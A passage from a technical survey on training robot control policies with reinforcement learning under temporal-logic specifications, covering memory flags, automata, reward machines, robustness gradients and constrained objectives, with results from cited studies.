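Kalagarla and colleagues add one more flag, *fin*, for the outer operator. It has a placeholder value until the run is long enough to check φ for the first time. After that, if the outer operator is "always", *fin* is 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on. If the outer operator is "eventually", *fin* is 0 until the first success and 1 from then on. A run satisfies the specification exactly when *fin* is 1 at the end, so the satisfaction probability can be written as an expected sum. The policy can also depend on the step number, and therefore on the time remaining.

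The augmented state space stays small. In one of Kalagarla and colleagues' tasks, a robot on a 6 by 6 grid must reach a corner region and remain there for one more step. The counter and *fin* have three values each, so there are 36 × 3 × 3 = 324 augmented states. A patrol of two regions on a 4 by 4 grid needs 16 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768. (The paper gives the counter's range as 0 to T, but its rules and these totals both require T + 1.)

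In 2020 Venkataraman and colleagues compared flags and windows on a patrol task. A robot on a 6 by 6 grid had to visit two regions within every h steps. They trained it for 10,000 runs with Q-learning, which in its basic form stores an estimated value for every combination of state and action.

| | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values with flags | 2,916 | 8,100 | 11,664 |
| Stored values with windows | 17,000 | 1 million | 8.1 million |
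| Training time with flags | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Training time with windows | 21 minutes | 290 minutes | ran out of memory |
| Runs satisfying the formula, with flags | 68% | 82% | 84% |

The figures for windows exclude sequences that the robot cannot produce by moving between neighbouring cells. At h = 2, the window method needed about ten times as much training to reach similar satisfaction rates. The low rate at h = 2 is probably due in part to the task itself, since 7% of moves did not go as intended and the schedule left little time to recover.

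Ikemoto and Ushio adapted flags for neural networks in 2022, as part of their training method with a learned multiplier. They rescaled each flag to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For the recurring task, using flags reduced the input from 300 numbers to 5 (the robot's position, its heading and two flags). Training with 300 numbers failed to improve the return for the specification, but with 5 the robot learned the task. They ran each version ten times but tried only one size of network, so the result does not rule out learning from long windows in general.

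### Where counters fail

A counter keeps the process Markov only if its next value is determined by the current augmented state and the system's next state. Ikemoto and Ushio show that this holds when all the sub-formulae's time bounds end at the same step, even if they start at different steps.

Suppose instead that φ combines F[0,7](x ≥ 0.2) with F[2,4](x ≥ 0). A program has to wait seven steps to check φ from a given starting step, and by then F[2,4] concerns positions three to five steps old. When the run moves on by one step, the position from two steps ago enters that interval, and neither the counters nor the current state contains it. The policy therefore also needs the two previous positions. In general, if the latest and earliest end points of the intervals differ by d steps, the policy needs d − 1 past states. It needs none when the difference is one step, but when the difference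 is large it again has to store most of the window.

Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every inner operator the same time bound. They also exclude "until" and allow only two nested layers of temporal operators. Aksaray and colleagues have the same two-layer limit. A window as long as the whole run could handle any formula with time bounds, but would be impractically large for most tasks.

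*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) allows deeper nesting by choosing times for the subgoals before the run starts. If a formula requires visits to regions A and B within 160 steps, the method might assign A to step 35 and B to step 120. The policy receives these times, the step number, the number of subgoals completed and, for each region to avoid, a flag that records any violation. A separate search proposes the times, using the learner's estimates of how well each choice will turn out. Across five simulated environments, the method improved the task success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best alternative.

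The method excludes "or" and any "eventually" inside an "always", so it cannot handle Ikemoto and Ushio's recurring task. For a subgoal such as staying in a region for 20 steps, the printed rule for recording progress also checks only the beginning and end of the interval, so a robot could leave in between and still get credit. Other parts of the reward discourage this, including the robustness of the whole run at the last step.

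### Following an automaton

Counters can also be wasteful. The wheeled robot's specification, F[0,T](d_goal < 0.5) ∧ G[0,T](d_obs > 0.5), fits Kalagarla and colleagues' rules if the outer operator covers a single step. With T = 100, each of the two counters has 102 possible values, but the robot only needs to remember whether it has reached the goal and whether it has touched the obstacle.

An automaton can store this in three states: "not yet arrived", "arrived" and "violated". When the robot first enters the goal, the automaton moves from "not yet arrived" to "arrived". If the robot touches the obstacle, the automaton moves from either of these states to "violated" and stays there. The policy receives the automaton's state along with the robot's position and heading.

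Software can build such automata from formulas in linear temporal logic. Shah and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a finite set of states, an initial state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of true and false propositions. Some states are accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. In the example above, "arrived" is the accepting state, and the automaton stays there unless the robot touches the obstacle.

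One of Shah and colleagues' tasks is to keep visiting red, yellow and green regions forever while avoiding a blue one:

G( F red ∧ F yellow ∧ F green ) ∧ G ¬blue

The automaton waits for red, then yellow, then green, then enters its accepting state and starts again. The formula does not prescribe an order, but a run that visits all three colours infinitely often will also complete this sequence infinitely often.

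Some formulas depend on the future in a way that no record of the past can settle. With F G (d_goal < 0.5), for example, the robot's history cannot show whether it is now in the goal for good. A limit-deterministic automaton handles this with two groups of states and special jump actions that lead only from the first group to the second. For this formula, the automaton stays in the first group until the policy chooses to jump. It then enters a state in which any departure from the goal leads to permanent rejection. All accepting states are in the second group, where the propositions alone determine each move.

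The system and the automaton form a product Markov decision process whose states are pairs (s, b), where s is the system's state and b is the automaton's. An ordinary action a moves the system to s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the propositions that are true at s′ then determine the automaton's next state. A jump changes b and leaves s unchanged. The product has as many states as the number of system states times the number of automaton states. The method remains model-free because the automaton comes from the formula and the learner needs only the truth values of the propositions in each state.

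These automata have no clocks, so a deadline of 100 steps takes about 100 extra states. Kalagarla and colleagues' counter is a small automaton of this kind, with T + 2 states. Counting steps doesn't work when observations arrive at irregular times. Aksaray and colleagues chose windows because they considered it difficult to build an automaton for signal temporal logic, which has time bounds.

### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

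A reward machine is an automaton that also issues a reward at each step or transition. In 2026, two groups combined reward machines with signal temporal logic.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), the designer draws the reward machine by hand and uses formulas to trigger its transitions. A formula's robustness is often undecided in the middle of a run, so the program computes lower and upper bounds on its final value. A transition can occur once the lower bound is high enough or the upper bound is low enough. The policy receives the machine's state and, optionally, the robustness of some short formulas over the most recent steps.

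In one test, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key and then open a door. The test compared agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with and without the machine. On a 12 by 12 grid, the mean score over five trained agents was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The spread of the scores suggests that only one of the five agents without the machine succeeded. On a 7 by 7 grid there was no difference. The machine supplies memory and also attaches rewards to its transitions, so the test does not show which of the two helped.

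The cart-pole test by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows what can go wrong with hand-written rewards. The cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B while balancing a pole. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 per step and never went on to B, ending with a total of about 800. The researchers then added a formula that ended the run if the cart spent 300 steps in a row on A's side of the track. With that rule, all ten training attempts reached totals of about 3,000. But the designer had to notice the problem first, and the method doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring policy satisfies a given specification.

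Bozkurt and colleagues instead derive the machine from the formula, and they allow any nesting of operators, with or without time bounds. Their example requires a robot to reach the stretch from 3 to 5 eventually and, after that, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves:

F G ( outside → F[0,1] inside )

Each departure starts a deadline, and several deadlines can run at once, so the machine keeps a memory list in which each entry has its own clock and probabilities for the automaton's states. It uses probabilities because it treats each position as slightly uncertain. A robot exactly on the boundary counts as half inside, and one at least 0.5 within it counts as fully inside. When a new deadline starts, part of the probability moves to a new entry with its clock at zero. The reward is a constant r, here 0.1, times the total probability in accepting states.

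| Position | Time since last observation | Change to the memory list | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | The policy jumps to the accepting state | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | The robot counts as 40% outside; half of that, 0.2, starts a deadline | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | Half of the first deadline's 0.2 counts as a return in time; another 0.2 starts a second deadline | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | The first deadline expires with 0.1 left, which counts as a failure; the second deadline's 0.2 counts as a return in time | 0.09 |

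The list makes the rewards Markovian, so standard algorithms can use them. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. Few tasks can meet that condition, because it requires the full reward at every step, including the first. Under the paper's discounting, each step in a non-accepting state multiplies the later return by 1 − r². With r = 0.1, a robot that needs 45 steps to reach its goal gets a return of at most 0.64, even if it never fails. A smaller r brings this maximum closer to 1.

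A return below 1 is also hard to interpret as a satisfaction probability, because the reward averages over the entries in the list. In the run above, the missed deadline lowers the reward by only a tenth of its full value from then on. If a designer used this return as J_φ and set the threshold ℓ to 0.9, the constraint would not ensure that 90% of runs satisfied the specification.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a robotic hand. In each one, a position x had to exceed 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target. They compared the method with policies that received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, and with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. All of them trained with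 PPO for 400,000 steps.

On the version without a deadline, the reward machine quickly reached satisfaction rates of about 100%, and the alternatives came close in only one environment. Adding the deadline made the alternatives much worse, while the reward machine still satisfied the specification in nearly all runs. Since runs lasted at most 500 steps, the policy with 500 observations had the whole history and still did badly. However, the alternatives trained on robustness and the reward machine on its own rewards, so part of the gap may come from the reward rather than the memory.

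The memory list can also fill up. In the harder version, a robot that spends 20 steps beyond x = 3 starts 20 deadlines, although meeting the earliest would meet them all. The tests allowed 50 entries, and the machine treats any extra ones as failures. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest merging related entries into intervals, but they have not yet built this.

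## Training a policy to maximise robustness

With the necessary memory in the state, a learner can search for the parameters θ that give the highest average robustness over the policy's runs:

J_ρ(θ) = E[ ρ(τ) ]

Here τ is a run and ρ(τ) is its robustness for the specification φ.

### From parameters to actions

The form of the policy determines what θ contains and which training methods can adjust it. In 2017 Li, Ma and Belta used a time-varying linear-Gaussian controller, which draws the action at step t from a normal distribution:

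a_t ~ N( K_t s_t + k_t, C_t )

The feedback gain matrix K_t sets how the action responds to the state. The feed-forward term k_t is the part of the action that doesn't depend on the state, and the covariance C_t sets how much the action varies at random. The wheeled robot has three state variables and two actions, so each step has 6 parameters for K_t, 2 for k_t and 3 for C_t, or 1,100 for a run of 100 steps. Because every step has its own parameters, the controller can respond differently to the same state at different times. But it works best near a single path. A robot that starts elsewhere gets the same linear corrections, which may steer it into the obstacle.

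A Gaussian neural network also draws actions from a normal distribution, but it computes the mean from the state, using the same weights at every step. If the formula has deadlines, the step number must therefore be one of the inputs. The networks in Meng and colleagues' method, TGPO, have three layers of 512 units, which gives a policy with five inputs and two actions about 530,000 weights. Unlike a linear controller, such a policy can respond differently in different parts of the floor.

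A deterministic network always outputs the same action for a given state. The training program must therefore add noise to explore other actions, and an algorithm can improve the network directly only by estimating how the score changes with the action.

### A gradient that needs only scores

For a policy with random actions, there is a way to estimate the gradient of J_ρ from runs and their scores alone. Let p_θ(τ) be the probability of run τ under the policy. Then J_ρ is the integral of p_θ(τ) ρ(τ) over all runs. Since the gradient of p_θ equals p_θ times the gradient of log p_θ,

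∇J_ρ = E[ ρ(τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities in p_θ(τ) into a sum, and θ appears only in the policy's terms:

∇J_ρ = E[ ρ(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

This is the likelihood-ratio gradient. It does not contain the environment's transition probabilities P, so the method is model-free. Robustness appears as a scalar reward at the end of the run, and the formula does not contain its derivative. The method can therefore use exact robustness, and smoothing matters only for methods that pass gradients through the states of the run.

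Suppose one turning command has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The robot turns by 0.1 in one run, with robustness 0.2, and by −0.1 in another, with robustness −0.3. For a normal distribution, the gradient of log π with respect to the mean is the deviation from the mean divided by the variance, here +10 and −10. The estimated gradient of expected robustness is (0.2 × 10 + (−0.3) × (−10)) / 2 = 2.5, so the update raises the mean towards the turn that gave higher robustness.

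The gradient estimate is noisy because a run of 100 steps has 100 random actions but only one score, and the estimate weights all the actions by that score. Subtracting a constant from every score, such as the recent average, reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, because ∇ log p_θ averages to zero. The remaining noise can still be large. For example, if a parameter shifts the mean action equally at all 100 steps and each action has a standard deviation of 0.2, the summed gradient of log π has a standard deviation of √100 / 0.2 = 50. If scores typically differ from their average by 0.5, each run's estimate is off by about 25, and averaging 625 runs still leaves an error of about 1.

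PPO uses the same gradient in modified form. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state, which helps to judge individual actions. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the action probabilities.

### Temporal logic policy search

Li, Ma and Belta's algorithm gets more from each run by using the formula's gradient. The formula shows which changes to the states would raise the score, although it can't show which actions would produce them. Each update has five steps:

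1. Sample N runs with the current policy.
2. For each run τⁱ, find an altered run τ̄ⁱ that has the highest smoothed robustness within a squared distance ε of the original.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the altered runs, using their mean and covariance.
4. Compute the density pⁱ of each original run under this distribution, and give the run the weight wⁱ = exp(α pⁱ) / Σ_j exp(α pʲ), where α is a constant that the user tunes.
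5. Set the new feed-forward terms and covariances to weighted averages:

k_t′ = Σ wⁱ k_tⁱ
C_t′ = Σ wⁱ (k_tⁱ − k_t′)(k_tⁱ − k_t′)ᵀ

The paper doesn't define k_tⁱ, but it is most naturally read as run i's effective feed-forward term, which is the run's action minus the feedback K_t s_t. Keeping the feedback gains fixed leaves fewer parameters to learn. The altered runs serve as a target, and the policy moves towards those of its own actions that came closest to that target. The robot never drives the altered runs.

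Suppose three runs used turning terms of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 at some step and received weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new term is 0.30 and the new variance is 0.018, compared with 0.027 if the weights had been equal. The policy explores less whenever a few runs get most of the weight, and it stops exploring if one run gets all of it. In the 2017 experiments, exploration fell rapidly during the first 10 updates and the policy improved little after the 40th. Li, Ma and Belta found that a schedule for damping the covariance helped.

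The weight formula in step 4 can give useless weights when computed directly. A run with 200 steps and six state variables is a point in 1,200 dimensions, where densities are extremely large or small. If every variable has a standard deviation of 0.5, the density at the centre is about 10⁻¹¹⁸, so the exponentials all equal 1 and every run gets the same weight. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the density is about 10¹⁴⁸ and one run gets all the weight. Replacing pⁱ with its logarithm avoids both problems. The fit in step 3 must also treat time steps as independent, as the paper's model does, because 40 runs are far too few to estimate a full covariance in 1,200 dimensions.

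Step 2 ignores how the vehicle moves. The paper says that each update yields runs with higher expected robustness, but it also says, when discussing the results, that training can diverge when β is small or the learning rate is large. This is partly because the distance limit applies to the run as a whole. With ε = 2, the optimiser could move each of 200 positions by 0.1 or a single position by 1.41. For "eventually reach the goal", most of the gradient falls on the step nearest the goal, which favours the single large move, even though no steering command could produce it.

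When ε is small, some of the sampled runs lie close to the altered ones, and their weights show which actions helped. When ε is large, the target can lie beyond anything the vehicle has done, and the run nearest to it may be nearest for reasons unrelated to satisfying the formula. The update then copies that run's actions, the next batch starts from a worse policy, and the error can grow. A small β makes this worse because the runs are then altered to increase a smoothed score that can differ considerably from robustness.

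Li, Ma and Belta tested the algorithm in 2017 on a simulated car with a forward speed and a steering angle. One task was to reach a square goal while avoiding a round obstacle. The harder task was to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding the obstacle. The algorithm made 50 updates with 40 runs each, for a total of 2,000 runs of 200 steps. During training the car could drive through the obstacle, but the penalty grew the deeper it went. This worked better than ending the run at first contact with a single penalty.

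The policy satisfied the easier specification after about 30 updates and the harder one after about 50. The baseline was relative entropy policy search, which gives more weight to higher-scoring runs and limits how far the distribution over runs can move. The baseline received exact robustness as a reward at the end of each run. The two methods performed about equally on the easier task, but temporal logic policy search learned faster and reached higher robustness on the harder one. This fits the idea that the formula's gradient is most useful when good runs are rare. However, the learning curves show average robustness, and the paper doesn't report satisfaction rates.

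### When higher average robustness means more violations

Average robustness and satisfaction probability are different objectives, and Aksaray and colleagues stated them as two separate problems in 2016. Suppose one policy has a robustness of +10 or −1 with equal chance, and another always has a robustness of 0.1. The first satisfies the specification in only half of its runs, while the second always satisfies it. Training to maximise average robustness would still select the first policy, because its average is 4.5.

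The wheeled robot can face a similar choice between two routes. Suppose one scores 0.4 in 80% of runs and −0.2 in the rest, for an average of 0.28, while the other scores 0.2 every time. Maximising the average would select the first route, even though it fails in 20% of runs and the second never fails. Bozkurt and colleagues, who built reward machines for signal temporal logic, rejected expected robustness as an objective for this reason and used it only as an extra measure in evaluation.

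Maximising robustness can conflict with satisfying the specification only when there is some randomness, such as noise, varied starting states or random actions. If every run starts in the same state and nothing is random, the policy with the highest robustness satisfies the specification whenever any policy can.

Average robustness does give a weak guarantee if the score has a maximum ρ_max. Violating runs contribute nothing positive to the average, and satisfying runs contribute at most ρ_max each, so

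satisfaction probability ≥ E[ρ] / ρ_max

The policy with an average robustness of 4.5 is guaranteed to satisfy its requirement with a probability of at least 45%. The wheeled robot's robustness can't exceed 0.5, the radius of its goal, so an average of 0.3 guarantees a probability of at least 60%.

Capping the score limits the reward for satisfying the formula by a wide margin. With a cap of 0.1, the policy that fails half the time averages −0.45 and the reliable one averages 0.1, so the reliable policy correctly ranks higher. However, the size of violations still affects the average. A policy that fails by 5 in 10% of runs averages −0.41 under this cap, so it ranks below one that fails by 0.1 in 20% of runs, which averages 0.06.

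The likelihood-ratio gradient doesn't need the derivative of the score, so it can be used to maximise the satisfaction probability directly. If a run scores 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected score equals that probability. But this score doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. If one run in 1,000 satisfies the formula, about 96% of batches of 40 runs contain no success, and the estimated gradient for those batches is zero.

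### Timed subgoals instead of one final score

TGPO's preset times for subgoals also make it possible to give rewards during the run. The method translates the formula into such subgoals and into invariants, conditions that must hold throughout an interval:

| Part of the formula | Becomes |
|---|---|
| F[a,b] A | reach A at a chosen time t₁ between a and b |
| G[a,b] A | keep A true from a to b |
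| A U[a,b] B | reach B at a chosen time t₁ between a and b, and keep A true until then |

The times in nested operators add. In F[5,20](A ∧ F[10,20] B), the robot reaches A at t₁ and B between 10 and 20 steps later. The wheeled robot's specification becomes one subgoal (reaching the goal at t₁) and one invariant (avoiding the obstacle for the whole run).

Once the times are fixed, the program can reward progress at every step. The reward includes 0.5 times the margin for the current subgoal, which is negative while the robot is outside it. The policy receives 20 for completing a subgoal and another 20 for having completed them all without a violation. After an invariant fails, each step carries a penalty of between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the environment. The reward at the last step also includes the run's robustness. PPO trains the policy on the sum of these terms.

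Some schedules are impossible to meet. For example, if the wheeled robot starts in the far corner, it can't reach the goal by step 30, because even the straight path takes about 45 steps. The search for a good schedule therefore uses the critic's predictions. It repeatedly moves one of the times by one step, accepting every change that raises the prediction and accepting a change that lowers it by d with probability e^(−d). Each training batch mixes schedules from this search with random ones and some that have already produced high robustness.

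For a point moving in two dimensions, the full mixture gave a success rate of 89%, compared with 80% for random schedules alone and 54% for the critic's search alone. Meng and colleagues suggest that relying on the search too early keeps the policy from encountering better schedules, because the critic is still inaccurate.

The 2025 tests of TGPO covered the moving point, a wheeled robot, a seven-jointed arm, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged robot called Ant. Each environment had ten formulas, and each method trained with seven random seeds. Most runs lasted 100 steps, and Ant's lasted 200. On the moving point, TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of tests, slightly more than the 84.1% for a policy that received the whole history. On the drone it reached 86.5% and on Ant 61.6%, while most alternatives stayed below 10%. The testing favoured the alternatives, because the evaluation kept the most robust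 of their ten attempts from each starting state, while TGPO had only one attempt. On Ant, however, every method started with a controller that could already walk to a given point, so the policies had to learn only where to send it.

Another test on the moving point removed parts of the reward. All of these versions kept the step number and the memory flags in the state:

| Reward | Success rate |
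|---|---|
| Robustness at the last step only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and the penalty for broken invariants | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for each completed subgoal | 49.8% |
| Robustness, the penalty and the margin for the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| All terms | 89.0% |

Rewarding robustness alone worked badly, even though the policy had the memory it needed. The largest gain came from adding the margin for the current subgoal, which shows at every step whether the robot is getting closer. Memory was also necessary. When the reward combined robustness, the penalty and the margin, removing the flags lowered the success rate from 84.6% to 47.5%, and removing the step number as well lowered it to 11.4%.

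These gains come with the loss of a clear objective. TGPO's reward is a weighted sum with hand-picked weights, so a higher return does not necessarily mean a higher satisfaction probability. Meng and colleagues therefore judge the policies by their success rates and do not claim that training is guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Learning through a differentiable simulator

A differentiable simulator provides what temporal logic policy search lacks, a way to work out which actions would improve the states. Besides the next state f(s, a), it computes how that state changes with s and with a. Let D_t be the total effect on the score of a small change to the state at step t, with later actions held fixed. The program computes it backwards from the end of the run:

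D_t = ∂ρ/∂s_t + D_{t+1} ∂f/∂s_t
effect of action a_t on the score = D_{t+1} ∂f/∂a_t

For the wheeled robot, adding δ to the turning rate at one step changes the heading by 0.1δ. After 40 more steps at full speed, the robot is about 0.4δ to the side of its old path. One simulated run is enough to measure this effect, whereas estimating it with the likelihood-ratio gradient requires separating it from the random effects of all the other actions. The score must be smooth because the gradient now passes through it.

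Such methods are not strictly model-free because they use derivatives of the rule that gives the next state. A model-free learner doesn't have these derivatives and a physical robot can't provide them, so training has to take place in simulation. The finished policy can run without the simulator.

Long runs can also make the gradient far too large or too small, because the calculation multiplies one derivative per step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.05 per step grows to 131, and a factor of 0.95 shrinks to 0.006. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, put the practical limit at roughly 100 steps, but the limit depends on the system. When Meng and colleagues trained a deterministic network with robustness gradients, its success rate on the moving point held as runs grew to 1,000 steps. In that system, a shift in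 position carries over unchanged to the next step, so the factor is exactly 1. The same method did well on the arm, did much worse on the drone and failed completely on Ant. The failure on Ant was probably because the simulator's approximate gradients poorly matched the robot's contacts with the ground.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin avoid long chains of derivatives by replacing robustness with rewards from an automaton. These rewards add up over steps, so an algorithm can cut a run into short pieces, differentiate within each piece and use a critic to estimate the later rewards. Robustness can't be split this way because its minima and maxima are taken over the whole run.

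An ordinary automaton jumps from one state to another and has no useful gradient. Like the later reward machines for signal temporal logic, the paper's version spreads probability over the automaton's states and rewards the share in accepting ones. A proposition with margin g is true with

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

In one example, a car travelling at 10 m/s must brake and stop in a parking area without entering the grass beyond it. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. Outside that range, small changes in braking don't affect whether the car succeeds, but they still change the soft version of the reward. The slope of this soft reward shrinks quickly as the margin becomes more negative, from 0.20 at a margin of −1 to 0.00005 at −10.

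Soft transitions can also reward a policy for meeting a requirement it never meets. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a goal but stays 2.2 units short of it, where the proposition "in the goal" has probability 0.1. At each step, a tenth of the remaining probability moves permanently to the automaton state "arrived", which reaches 99.5% after 50 steps. If the robot never moves closer, with discount factors of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere, the soft return is about 0.999 while the exact return is 0. This gap exceeds the 0.91 limit in the paper's theorem, so the theorem fails here. The size of the effect depends on the units of length. With centimetres, as in the paper's experiments, a robot 10 cm short of a position would accumulate only about a 4% probability of "arrived" in 1,000 steps.

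The experiments used a pole on a cart and the legged robots Hopper, Cheetah and Ant, which had to stay above a safe height, speed up and then stop. They compared two algorithms that used the simulator's gradients with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that reuses stored experience. On the cart, the gradient-based algorithms reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. SAC learned nothing useful in 100 million steps with any of five random seeds, and PPO failed with one of them. On Hopper, PPO needed the full 100 million steps to match the gradient-based algorithms. These figures are all soft returns, so they do not directly measure satisfaction rates.

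The gradient-based algorithms depended on the smooth reward. When Bozkurt, Belta and Lin trained them on the ordinary automaton's rewards instead, the algorithms mostly did worse than PPO and SAC and learned no reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant. All the algorithms succeeded on much simpler formulas, such as one that requires reaching a modest speed once.

In 2026 robustness itself returned as the objective for this kind of training. Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, passed the gradient of smoothed robustness through a simulator and trained 64 policies together. To keep the computation manageable, they ignored one effect: a change to θ alters what the policy observes later in the run, and so alters its later actions. The update for policy i is

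(1/64) Σ_j [ K(θ_j, θ_i) g_j / α + ∇_{θ_j} K(θ_j, θ_i) ]

where g_j is the robustness gradient of policy j and α sets its influence. K is close to 1 if two policies choose similar actions in the same situations and close to 0 if they don't. The first term lets similar policies share their gradients. The second pushes them apart, so that they don't all settle on the same unsuccessful behaviour.

The six tasks involved a small drone and a robot arm. In "unlock", the drone had to wait in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter another within 2 seconds and then return home. In "cue", a signal selected a region that the robot had to avoid at first and occupy later. "Ping-pong" required hitting a ball into a target. In "pillars", the drone had to knock away two of five supports without upsetting the plate on top. The table gives the percentage of runs with positive exact robustness, averaged over six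 training attempts. TD-MPC2 is an algorithm that learns a model and plans with it.

| Task | 64 policies | One policy | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, unlock | 87.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drone, cue | 71.9 | 68.6 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 74.3 |
| Drone, ping-pong | 11.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone, pillars | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Arm, cue | 99.98 | 93.2 | 83.3 | 25.0 | 96.7 |
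| Arm, ping-pong | 35.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 trained on dense rewards that the researchers developed with an AI coding tool, so the table compares both rewards and algorithms. A separate test kept the 64 policies and the simulator's gradients but replaced robustness with the dense reward. Success fell from 87.7% to 45.2% on "unlock" and from 11.3% to zero on the drone's ping-pong task. The formula therefore contributed something beyond the gradients. The benefit of training 64 policies is harder to judge, because the single policy had only a sixty-fourth of the simulated runs and the full method could also use separate validation cases to choose its best policy.

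Zheng, Vasile and colleagues then tried new simulation-trained policies on a real drone. The drone completed the cue task in 37 of 60 attempts. In 60 attempts at ping-pong, it hit the ball into the target twice and crashed after one of those hits.

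## What the constraint can require

Training on robustness alone ignores fuel use. A designer who also wants to save fuel must first decide what the policy has to achieve on the specification φ, because "satisfy φ" can mean at least five different requirements.

The wheeled robot's two routes show how much the choice matters. The detour has a 98% satisfaction rate and uses 10 units of fuel, while the shortcut has an 82% rate and uses 6. Suppose successful runs on the shortcut arrive at step 50 with a robustness of 0.3, because the robot has time to drive well inside the goal. Successful runs on the detour arrive at step 80 with a robustness of 0.1. Failed runs score −0.1 on both routes, and the robot may pick its route at random before each run.

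| Requirement | In symbols | Cheapest way to meet it | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness above a threshold | E[ρ] ≥ 0.2 | Shortcut | 6 |
| Satisfaction probability above a threshold | Pr(φ) ≥ 0.9 | Each route half the time | 8 |
| Surrogate return above a threshold (here, a reward of 1 on safe arrival, discounted by 0.99 per step) | J_φ ≥ 0.45 | Shortcut | 6 |
| Choice only among policies of maximal satisfaction probability | π maximises Pr(φ) | Detour | 10 |
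| Satisfaction in every run | every possible run satisfies φ | Impossible | – |

The detour is more reliable than the shortcut, but it fails two requirements that the shortcut meets. Its mean robustness is 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the shortcut. Its surrogate return is 0.44, compared with 0.50, because its reward arrives 30 steps later.

A threshold on mean robustness is a weak way to ensure reliability. The highest possible robustness for this robot is 0.5, and the satisfaction probability is at least the mean robustness divided by that maximum. To guarantee a 90% satisfaction probability from this bound, the designer would have to require a mean of 0.45, so the robot would have to pass, on average, within 0.05 of the goal's centre. A threshold on the satisfaction probability constrains reliability directly, but it doesn't distinguish a graze from a head-on collision.

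Requiring the maximal satisfaction probability removes the need to choose a threshold, but any gain in probability then outweighs any amount of fuel. If a third route satisfied φ in 98.1% of runs and used 1,000 units of fuel, the robot would have to take it. And if no policy could satisfy φ in more than 60% of runs, a policy that failed in 40% of them would meet the constraint.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues defend this form in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) with an example about sending a packet between two computers. On one route, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the other, the hacker steals it with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the second route can deliver the packet without interference. A designer could instead use a recurring cost of R after the packet arrives and S after it is stolen. The average cost would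 then be R on the first route and pS + (1 − p)R on the second. The second route has a lower average cost only if R exceeds S, so the designer would have to assign a higher cost to delivery than to theft.

The strictest constraint requires the policy to satisfy the formula in every run. The noise in the robot's motion follows a normal distribution, which allows a push of any size, so no policy can rule out a collision. The requirement makes sense only when disturbances have a known limit. Testing can't establish that a policy meets it, because a policy that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure.

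### Turning a probability into an expected sum

A constrained Markov decision process limits an expected sum of per-step quantities, and a satisfaction probability is not such a sum. Kalagarla and colleagues convert it into one by giving a single reward at the end. Their augmented state contains the flag *fin*, which equals 1 at the last step H exactly when the run has satisfied the specification. The reward for the specification is

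r_φ = 1 at step H if *fin* = 1, and 0 in every other case

Each run therefore earns 1 or 0 in total, and the expected total is

J_φ(π) = 1 · Pr(φ) + 0 · (1 − Pr(φ)) = Pr(φ)

The problem "use as little fuel as possible while satisfying φ with probability at least q" becomes "maximise J(π) subject to J_φ(π) ≥ q". This is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process on the augmented state, and the conversion is exact.

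For the conversion to hold, the reward must come at the last step, because a robot that has reached its goal can still back into the obstacle. The sum must also have no discount, or the threshold must change to match. With a discount factor of 0.99 and runs of exactly 100 steps, each success would count as 0.366, so a requirement of 90% would become a threshold of 0.33. This correction works only because every success is rewarded at the same step. If the reward came on arrival, as in the third row of the table, no single correction would fit both routes.

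The disadvantage is that the learner gets no information about the specification until the run ends. That may not matter much with 36 grid cells and a short formula, as in one of Kalagarla and colleagues' tasks. But when positions are continuous and runs last 1,000 steps, the learner rarely succeeds by chance, and a reward at every step gives it more feedback.

### What a threshold of −40 allows

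Ikemoto and Ushio start from the strictest requirement, that the run itself satisfy the formula. They then replace it with a threshold on a surrogate return, J_φ ≥ ℓ, and use ℓ to set how cautious the policy is. Their recurrence task, in which the robot must keep visiting both regions within a time limit, shows how much the two requirements can differ.

At each step the program looks at a window of the last 100 positions. The reward is −e^(−β) if the window includes visits to both regions, and −1 if it doesn't. With β = 100, e^(−β) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is zero for all practical purposes. The surrogate return is therefore minus the discounted number of violating windows:

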